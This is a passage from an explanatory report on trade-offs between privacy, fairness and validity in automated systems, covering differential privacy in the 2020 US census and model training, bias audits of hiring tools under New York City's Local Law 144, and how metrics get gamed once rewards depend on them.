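| | Budget of 4.5 | Budget of 12.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lands that lost over 10% of their total population | 41 | 18 |
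| Lands that lost over 10% of residents who identified only as Native | 109 | 60 |
| Lands that lost their whole population | 3 | 2 |
| Largest loss of total population on one land | 1,107 | 242 |

Many lands gained people instead, and every land whose count fell to zero had fewer than 15 residents. But the bureau's accuracy target covered only places with at least 500 people, and 353 of the 617 lands were smaller than that. The algorithm could therefore meet its target while producing inaccurate counts for most tribal lands.

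The bureau raised the budget again, to 19.61, for the final redistricting data. The web page *Final demonstration census data* finds that these settings produced smaller errors in 2010 tract populations than the April version did. Example data from the National Academies show that, even with the final settings, a county's published Native population can be much larger or smaller than the true one.

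All of these comparisons use 2010 data. Outsiders cannot repeat them for 2020 because individual census records stay confidential for 72 years. Datta and colleagues write that differential privacy in the 2020 census cut the population of reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average, but they don't say which data release the figure comes from. That loss is far larger than those in the April 2021 tests, so the figure probably describes an early version rather than the final counts.

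The clearest loss in the final data is detail. The bureau acknowledged that it published fewer tables for tribes than in 2010 because of privacy concerns, according to the Associated Press' *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data* (2023). The National Indian Council on Aging's *Tribal nations face more limited 2020 census data* reports that more than 80% of tribes will not get the full set of detailed demographic data they had in 2010.

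The bureau defends differential privacy as the only framework that can provably protect the census against known and emerging threats while producing useful data (*Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods*, 2021). The reconstruction supports the case for stronger protection, but it does not determine how large the privacy budget should be or which places should get the most accurate counts. These were clearly policy choices, since the bureau more than quadrupled the budget from its lower April setting to the final one. The bureau deserves credit for making them visible. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the effects on redistricting, praises it for publishing working code and documentation, and tribes could measure their losses only because it released the test data.

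### Private training and under-represented groups

Training a model privately can also hurt small groups. DP-SGD limits how much each training example can change the model, and adds noise. Examples from a small group lose more of their influence, because the model has seen few others like them and they would often change it a lot.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They kept 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained a model with an epsilon of 6.23. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the 2s fell from 99% to 98%, while accuracy on the 8s fell from 97% to 77%. With either the limit or the noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them.

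They found the same pattern in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and in a classifier of tweets with few examples of African-American English. Group size was not the only cause, since the private model still recognised reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were fairly rare. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the unequal loss to the amount of data, differences in the groups' features and the limit on each example's influence.

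Later work found that the harm depends on the metric. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained models on six datasets with an epsilon of 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six. The gap in accuracy between groups grew on four, but the gap in precision grew on only one. An earlier study suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers tune the private model's training settings instead of copying them from an ordinary model. When Demelius and colleagues did this, the accuracy gap narrowed on three datasets, but it became as small as the ordinary model's on only one. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information, which the privacy budget should include.

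Starting from a model pretrained on public data may help more. Berrada, De and colleagues (*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, 2023) fine-tuned such models on medical images with differential privacy and found that gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in models trained without it. Pretraining does not guarantee this result. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier also started from a pretrained model, and private training still widened its accuracy gap. The privacy budget does not cover the public data used for pretraining.

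More training data should also reduce the effect of privacy on fairness. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that there is a limit on how much the fairness of a private model can differ from that of the best non-private one. The limit is roughly proportional to √p / n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The proof covers a class of mathematically simple models that excludes most neural networks. It also limits only the difference in fairness between the two models, so both could still be unfair.

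Small groups can get less privacy as well as less accuracy. Datta and colleagues cite research in which fairness constraints made models leak more about minority groups, because the constraints gave those groups' few records more influence. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a training method that evens out privacy risk across groups. In over 90% of cases, the method did not increase the risk for the better-protected groups, so it mostly avoided levelling down. It slightly reduced accuracy and did not remove unfairness in the model's decisions.

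### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some theorems seem to rule out private and fair classifiers altogether. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, state that differential privacy can make exactly equal error rates impossible, even for an algorithm that knows the data of the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out a gap in their proof and proves a stronger result. If an algorithm has a delta of zero and always produces an approximately fair classifier, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same decision. This is true for any finite epsilon. The proof has four steps:

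1. Suppose the algorithm can produce a certain classifier from one dataset. With a delta of zero, it must have some chance of producing it from any neighbouring dataset, because no finite factor turns a probability of zero into a positive one.
2. A chain of small changes connects any dataset to any other, so the algorithm could produce this classifier from every dataset.
3. The algorithm only ever produces fair classifiers, so this one must be fair for every possible population.
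4. If the classifier approves one type of person and rejects another, there is a population for which it is unfair. For example, group A could consist of the rejected type and nearly always repay its loans, while group B consists of the approved type and nearly always defaults.

The conclusion holds only if delta is exactly zero, fairness has no exceptions, and every conceivable population is allowed. Cummings and colleagues also give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalized odds, using a small positive delta. Agarwal accepts that real populations are probably less extreme than those the theorem allows, and Mangold and colleagues call the cases behind such theorems unrealistic. A company can still build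 a private model that is fair enough to use, even if it cannot promise perfect fairness on every run.

Other theorems also depend on the size of epsilon. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) considers where to put a public facility on a street when almost exactly half the people live at each end. One person's move changes which end has the majority, and a private method has to hide that move. Any such method with a delta of zero has at least a 1 / (1 + e^ε) chance of making a very unfair choice for at least one of these arrangements. That minimum is 27% with an epsilon of 1 and 0.7% with an epsilon of 5.

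Fairness can also be costly without any privacy requirement. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example that works for 160 loan applicants:

| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, weaker record | 60 | 27 |
| Group A, stronger record | 20 | 15 |
| Group B, weaker record | 40 | 30 |
| Group B, stronger record | 40 | 32 |

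Approving everyone gives 104 correct decisions. Rejecting the first row raises this to 110, but the lender then approves only 15 of the 42 reliable applicants in group A and all 62 in group B. To satisfy equal opportunity, it would have to reject reliable applicants in group B too, which would lose more correct decisions than rejecting the first row gained. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is therefore to approve everyone. If the lender had also trained its model privately, it might have blamed privacy for a loss of accuracy that the fairness requirement alone had caused.

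Individual fairness is more compatible with privacy than group fairness is. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) explains that individual fairness generalises differential privacy, since both require similar inputs to give similar probabilities of each output.

### Explanations and training data

Explanations of a model's decisions can reveal whether someone's record was in its training data, and people who collect enough explanations may also be able to build a close copy of the model. Adding noise or hiding attributes to protect the data can make it harder to explain what influenced a decision.

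Careful design avoids part of this conflict. Differential privacy is robust to post-processing, so a bank can explain a privately trained model without using more of the privacy budget, as long as the explanation depends only on the model and the applicant's own record. LIME meets this condition if it makes its altered copies of the record without consulting the training data. SHAP needs a baseline, and averaging real customers' records to get one would use their data again. The bank could instead use an invented applicant as the baseline, or add noise to the average.

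The private model may still be less accurate for small groups, in which case the bank has solved its transparency problem but made its model less fair. The bank could instead limit who sees what. An applicant needs the reasons for one decision, while an inspector who has to examine thousands can do so under a duty of confidentiality.

### Collecting sensitive attributes

A company that does not know its applicants' race cannot directly check whether it treats racial groups differently. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because facts such as an address can act as a proxy for race.

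In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask for this information, and many must report it under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Regulators can therefore compare mortgage approvals by race, but for credit cards they may have to guess race from names and addresses. The public mortgage data omit credit scores because of fears that applicants could be re-identified, so an outsider who finds unequal approval rates can't tell how much of the difference credit scores would explain.

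Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems collect and use specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Unlike the US mortgage rules, the article does not require anyone to collect the data, so regulators may have no data to compare. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to more systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so the rules in force may have changed.

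Differential privacy can reduce the risk of using sensitive attributes such as race. Jagielski and colleagues designed their algorithms for cases where rules restrict these attributes, and the resulting model reveals little about any one person's race. They found that the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and privacy can be milder if the system may also use group membership when it makes decisions, but that may be illegal in lending. Someone still has to hold the attribute during training, so a legal way to collect it is still needed.

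### Recording the trade-off

Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes the limits as a frontier between privacy, fairness and usefulness. A system on the frontier can improve on one only by getting worse on another, but many systems are far from it. Developers can check whether theirs is by building several versions and comparing them. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease, using data from 50,000 patients in a large group and 500 in a small one. The private versions below have the same total privacy budget, and the numbers are invented.

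| Version | Ill patients detected, large group | Ill patients detected, small group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 88% |
| Private training with copied settings | 88% | 70% |
| Private training with its own settings | 89% | 78% |
| Private training after public pretraining | 89% | 84% |

The first private version's detection rate for the small group is 18 percentage points lower than the non-private version's, but better methods recover 14 of those points, so the hospital should not attribute the whole loss to privacy. If it also plans to impose a fairness constraint, it should test that constraint with and without privacy protection to see which requirement causes which loss.

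The hospital can then record its decision:

1. **The requirements.** State the privacy budget, the fairness metric and the explanations that the system must provide, and whether each comes from a law or from the hospital's own policy.
2. **Who bears the loss.** Give absolute numbers for each group. Here, private training after public pretraining misses 40 more cases per 1,000 ill people in the small group and 10 more in the large one. If a group is too small for a reliable estimate, say so.
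3. **What the developers tried.** List every version with its results, and any new risk it created, such as unprotected pretraining data. Include options that they rejected because of cost, such as collecting more data from the small group.
4. **Who decided.** Name the person or committee, the people they consulted, and the requests they refused, with reasons. Tribal leaders asked the Census Bureau to publish exact populations for their lands, and it did not. It also declined to keep the combined population of each state's tribal lands exact, although it did so for whole states. The National Congress of American Indians found the reason for that difference unclear.
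5. **When to reconsider.** Set a date, and name events that would reopen the decision earlier, such as a better training method or a new attack.

Consultation can change which loss people prefer. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Randall Akee urged the bureau to discuss epsilon with tribal governments, because they might value accurate counts more than the privacy they would lose. Tribal members might disagree, since an accurate count benefits the whole community while a leak harms the person whose data it exposes. The record should therefore distinguish what a group's representatives accepted from what the people whose data are at risk accepted.

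## Auditing a metric and the claims made from it

A hospital that records its trade-offs usually calculates the recorded figures itself. An independent auditor checks those figures and the claims the hospital bases on them. Both checks are necessary because a correct figure can accompany an unsupported claim, as happened with pymetrics' "fair and unbiased" claim.

A sound audit has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim.
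2. Check that the metric can support it.
3. Fix the metric, the groups and the threshold in advance.
4. Obtain the data independently.
5. Compute the metric with its margin of error.
6. Compare the result with outcomes after deployment.
7. Publish the results and their limits.

The first three steps have to come before anyone sees the results, because afterwards someone can usually find a claim, metric or grouping that makes the system look good.

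### From the claim to the metric

A company's claim that "our tool is fair" is too vague to audit. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "From January to June 2026, version 3 of the tool recommended women for customer-service jobs at no less than 80% of the rate for men." The company would need other evidence to claim more than that.

| Claim about a hiring tool | Evidence it needs |
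|---|---|
| It recommends men and women at similar rates | Selection rates for everyone it assessed |
| It gives the same person the same result | Repeated assessments with irrelevant details changed |
| It prefers better-qualified applicants | Pairs of applicants where the better one is known |
| It predicts job performance | Later performance, including that of some people it would have rejected |

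Selection rates cannot support the third claim, since a tool that picks at random has an impact ratio of about 1.0. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 real job adverts and used language models to write a CV that met each advert's requirements exactly. They made a stronger version by adding qualifications the employer preferred, and a weaker one by removing some it required. Within each pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, so the right choice was clear without any hiring records.

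The researchers asked nine language models to choose between such candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 96% of pairs, and many models scored 95% or lower. When two equally qualified candidates differed only in signs of race or gender, the models often failed to treat them as equal. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates.

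The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger, newer ones did better, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do. The method is still useful, because an auditor can repeat it with new adverts and without the employer's data. But the test is easier than real hiring, where applicants usually have different strengths, so a tool that passes may still choose badly between them.

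### Choices to fix in advance

Before seeing any results, the auditor should record the metric, the groups, the threshold, the period and the rules for leaving anyone out. Otherwise, a company or auditor can try many analyses and report only one.

Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.75, with selection rates of 30% and 22.5%. In a sample of 500 people from each group, the tool has about a 27% chance of scoring above 0.8 by luck. If the company tests five separate samples and reports only the best result, the chance that the reported ratio is above 0.8 rises to about 80%. The published ratio would be correctly calculated, but a reader who didn't know about the other four would draw the wrong conclusion.

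Running many analyses can also make a good tool look bad. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Auditors should still look for problems that they did not anticipate. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in particular jobs only because they broke down the pooled figures. Auditors should report how many comparisons they made and which ones they planned, and check any surprising result on new data.

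A threshold may also need to change between settings. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method for flagging individual decisions that may be biased, and reports that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. It recommends setting the threshold on a labelled sample from each new setting. An auditor can keep this sample separate from the main test data and fix the threshold before the main test.

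The auditor should take the data from the system's own logs, or run the tool directly, and compare the number of records with an independent count of applications. Checking early whether the necessary data exist also helps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an audit of a public employment service that covered about 497,000 records and seven stages of the process. The records lacked applicants' qualifications and their later outcomes with employers, so the audit could not establish what caused the differences it measured.

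### The four-fifths rule and sampling error

Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73, which is below the four-fifths line of 0.8. But with so few people, luck could account for the gap. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)]

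where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here it is 0.242. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.242), or 1.61, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.18. If auditors repeated this procedure on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

| Applicants in each group | Men and women recommended | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
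|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 22 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 220 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,200 | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

With 100 applicants per group, the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a modest advantage. With 1,000 per group, women clearly have a lower selection rate, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. Only the largest sample shows that the ratio is below 0.8.

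A very large sample can make even a small difference statistically significant. If a tool recommends 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95 to 0.98. An audit should therefore report both the size of the gap and its margin of error.

The four-fifths rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool recommends most applicants. If it recommends 96% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. But it rejects 4% of the men and 20% of the women, so women are five times as likely to be turned down. The rule is also only a convention, so a ratio above 0.8 does not make a selection process legal, and a ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination.

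### Outcomes after deployment

Randomly assigning people to a tool is the strongest way to learn what it does in practice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, and 18% more people started work and stayed at least a month. Among hires with performance records, the researchers found no meaningful difference in performance.

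Human recruiters made all the final decisions, and most of the jobs were entry-level service roles. The experiment therefore supports using AI interviews within that process, but it doesn't support letting the AI choose whom to hire. The finding about performance is weaker than the one about retention because only some of the hires had performance records.

When outcomes take years to appear, an auditor can at least test consistency. The same review cites an audit of two commercial systems that infer personality. The audit used material from 94 people and varied details such as the file format. A score that changes with the file format is not a dependable measure of personality, though a stable score could still measure the wrong thing.

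The published report should state the claim, the version tested, the period, the number of people whose group was unknown, and the changes that would require a new audit, such as a new model or threshold. No audit can guarantee how a system will behave on cases the auditor did not examine.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Many of these steps are missing from the best-known law on bias audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023,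 according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

Under the department's rules, the auditor computes each group's selection rate if a tool selects people. If the tool gives scores, the auditor computes each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. Either way, the auditor works out impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Asian women.

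| Audit step | What the law and rules require |
|---|---|
| State a claim | Nothing |
| Choose a metric that supports it | The impact ratio, whatever the employer claims |
| Fix the groups and threshold | Groups defined in advance, but no minimum ratio |
| Obtain data independently | An auditor with no financial interest in the employer or vendor, who normally uses records of the tool's past use |
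| Compute the uncertainty | No margin of error |
| Compare with outcomes | Nothing on whether the tool predicts job performance |
| Publish the limits | The source of the data and the number of people in unknown categories |

The most important omission is a minimum acceptable ratio. In one of the rules' examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish this result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

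The scoring rate can also fail to show a disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. Suppose men's and women's scores both average 50 and follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the official ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it will interview 6.7% of the men and 3.0% of the women, a ratio of 0.45.

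Small groups make the results unstable. In another of the rules' examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. Comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate adds to the instability, because that rate may be high partly by chance. If a tool gave every applicant the same 26% chance of selection and each of the 14 combined groups had 100 people, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.55.

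The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they give a reason and publish the group's size and rate. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough. An auditor could leave out a group of 15,000 in a dataset of a million people, but would have to include a group of 9 in a dataset of 300. A margin of error would handle both cases better.

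The law also applies to fewer tools than its name suggests. Under the rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

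### What employers published

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), measured how often the public could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

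These low counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mainly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the search took place only months after enforcement began, so the percentages may not describe employers in general today.

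Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may really select most groups at similar rates, or employers with bad results may keep them private, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why. This evidence makes selective publication likely, but it cannot show how much selective publication accounts for the small number of low ratios.

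Auditors left out 20% of the ratios under the 2% rule, and most of the missing ones were for Indigenous groups. None of the reports contained enough explanation to help an applicant decide what to do.

### What auditors reported

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Many of the difficulties in auditing arose because the law places duties on employers, while the vendors of the tools often hold the data. Auditors described vendors who were reluctant to release it and confidentiality agreements that blocked access.

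The data that auditors did receive could be poor. The rules forbid inferring people's race or gender, but interviewees said the practice continued. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because that is roughly the national share. An impact ratio based on that assumption cannot show how the tool treats women. One auditor also said that the official guidance hardly covers how to select the data, which leaves room for a misleading choice.

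Interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some audited clients and also advised them on reducing bias, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Auditors who give advice can help a company improve its tool, but they then have a stake in the result. US law restricts similar combinations of services in financial auditing.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has failed to create an effective system of audits. Interviewees also credited the law with prompting some companies to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One auditor compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the next ones better. The interviews don't measure how common each problem is, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part.

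### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

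Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

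The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To test the system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would miss many violations, because applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, stronger reviews of bias audits, and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller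 had identified.

This reply is unconvincing on the main point, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints were misrouted. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law permits such enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. He has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect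 employees. Better enforcement could produce more and better audits, but the law would still not include a minimum ratio or a test of job performance.

### Requiring evidence of validity

Mukundan and colleagues argue that regulators should require organisations to justify the conclusions they draw about people from an AI system's output. Each organisation would prepare a "Validity Case" that states the claim behind its decisions, the evidence and assumptions that support it, and the uses that this evidence permits. It would need to address three questions:

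- **Construct validity:** does the output mean what the organisation says it means?
- **Internal validity:** does the evidence support the relationship that the organisation asserts?
- **External validity:** does that evidence apply to the people and the setting where the organisation will use the system?

A university that uses test scores to judge applicants' potential shows why the second question matters. Test scores partly reflect the quality of an applicant's school, which may also affect how well they do at university. If a model leaves out school quality, the weight it gives to the test score becomes

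b = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

where X₁ is the test score, X₂ is school quality, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights they would have in a model that included both. Suppose β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.4, and school quality rises by 0.5 points on average for each extra point on the test. The smaller model gives each test point a weight of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5. Its forecasts may be accurate, but two-fifths of that weight comes from schooling. The university would be wrong to treat the whole weight as evidence of a person's capacity to learn.

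A system that does well in testing may still lack external validity. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which models that detected pneumonia from X-rays performed differently across hospitals and could rely on clues specific to a hospital.

The proposed standard can be met. The proposal's example of a well-supported claim is that a system can detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and researchers compared the system's results with eye doctors' judgements. This supports the claim, but using the system to decide on treatment would need further evidence.

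If the evidence is too weak, the organisation would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. It could not use good results elsewhere to offset a serious weakness.

The legal basis is more tentative. Mukundan and colleagues start from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and required the state to justify interfering with it. They go beyond what the court decided by arguing that if a measure's benefit depends on an inference about someone, the benefit should count only as far as evidence supports the inference.

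One objection is that the evidence may be expensive or unavailable, especially for small employers. Mukundan and colleagues would have such an employer claim less, for instance by no longer treating a forecast of how long someone will stay in a job as a sign of diligence. Another is that employers might return to unvalidated interviews. Under the proposal, interviews and work samples need validation too, but a regulator that required it only for software could still encourage this shift.

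The argument is strongest as a criticism of laws that rely only on selection rates. Regulators would still need to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular decision. Independent reviewers would need to check each Validity Case, because the organisation that writes it benefits from a favourable conclusion.

### Bias-testing rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act already imposes some requirements of this kind. Mukundan and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, must test them, examine the data for bias and address their assumptions about what the data measure. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and cites the scientific limitations of such systems. When adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled the duties for high-risk systems to begin in August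 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so companies should check the current timetable.

The US has no equivalent federal duty to test hiring tools for bias. NIST's AI risk framework covers validity in detail but is voluntary. Evidence of validity usually matters only after someone finds a disparity, when an employer may have to justify its selection process.

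General discrimination law still applies to AI tools. *Pramana* (2026) reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a court conditionally certified a nationwide age-discrimination case against a software vendor as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools. A bias audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for age discrimination. Federal policy on unequal outcomes is less certain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

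States are moving in the other direction, though mostly without requiring audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for these decisions, but has postponed the detailed rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing scrutiny by California regulators.

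Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their tools and the data they use, but not to audit the tools. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily. Such evidence will be more credible if the employer can show that it chose the metric and the groups before seeing the results.

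## Using several metrics and limiting what depends on each

An employer that tests its hiring tool for bias could use the result to look for problems, or it could pay its software team a bonus for a better score. The bonus is riskier, even though the metric is the same. Anyone who adopts a metric therefore has to decide both whether it measures the right thing and how much should depend on it.

### Four uses of a metric

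A metric can serve as a diagnostic, a constraint, a pass mark or a target with rewards attached. The pressure to distort it generally rises in that order.

| Use | What follows from a bad score | How the metric tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Someone investigates | People ignore it, or start using it for something else |
| Constraint | The developer must change the system while pursuing another aim | The system settles just inside the limit |
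| Pass mark | The organisation loses something it needs, such as permission to sell a product | People retest, redefine the quantity or work only on cases near the line |
| Target with rewards | People earn less, and any improvement pays more | People neglect whatever the score leaves out |

Even without manipulation, chance errors make scores less reliable in the higher uses. Suppose each score is the sum of a goal and an error, as in the earlier model, and both are normally distributed with variance 1. If a regulator uses the scores only to decide what to ask, it isn't selecting systems, so the errors average zero. If it approves every system with an above-average score, the approved systems have an average score of 1.13 and an average goal of 0.56. If it gives a prize to the highest-scoring of 100 systems, the winner has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected goal of 1.77. On average,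 the winner's score overstates its goal by about three times as much as an approved system's score does.

Attaching rewards and penalties to a metric gives people a reason to manipulate it. In the 2000s, England's health service set hospitals a target for waiting times in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts research by Bevan and Hood, who found that some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but memory alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

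Setting a limit on a metric causes milder problems than maximising it, because a limit removes the incentive to push the score to extremes, where it is most likely to stop reflecting the goal. But limits still cause some problems. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) gives the example of airlines, which came to treat the legal maximum on crews' working hours as the number of hours to schedule.

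A metric's use can also change over time. British schools introduced a short phonics check to find young children at risk of reading problems. Manheim reports that it was useful for this but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Similarly, American insurers use mental health diagnoses to decide which treatments to pay for. If an insurer covers a drug for panic disorder but not for general anxiety, a doctor may be tempted to adjust the diagnosis. A company that introduces a fairness score as a diagnostic should therefore record that use and require new evidence before tying pay or approval to the score.

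### What more metrics can add

Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects.

The paper's evidence for using several metrics comes from business. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. The telecommunications company SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons. Both approaches seem sensible, but the paper cites no test of whether they reduced gaming.

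A better theoretical reason to add metrics is that people tend to neglect goods that a metric omits. Manheim points out that in a school judged only on reading and arithmetic, even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop art. But adding more written tests does not help if pupils can cheat on all of them, and the tests take time away from teaching.

Averaging several metrics can also reduce error. If n metrics of the same goal each have an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

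(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

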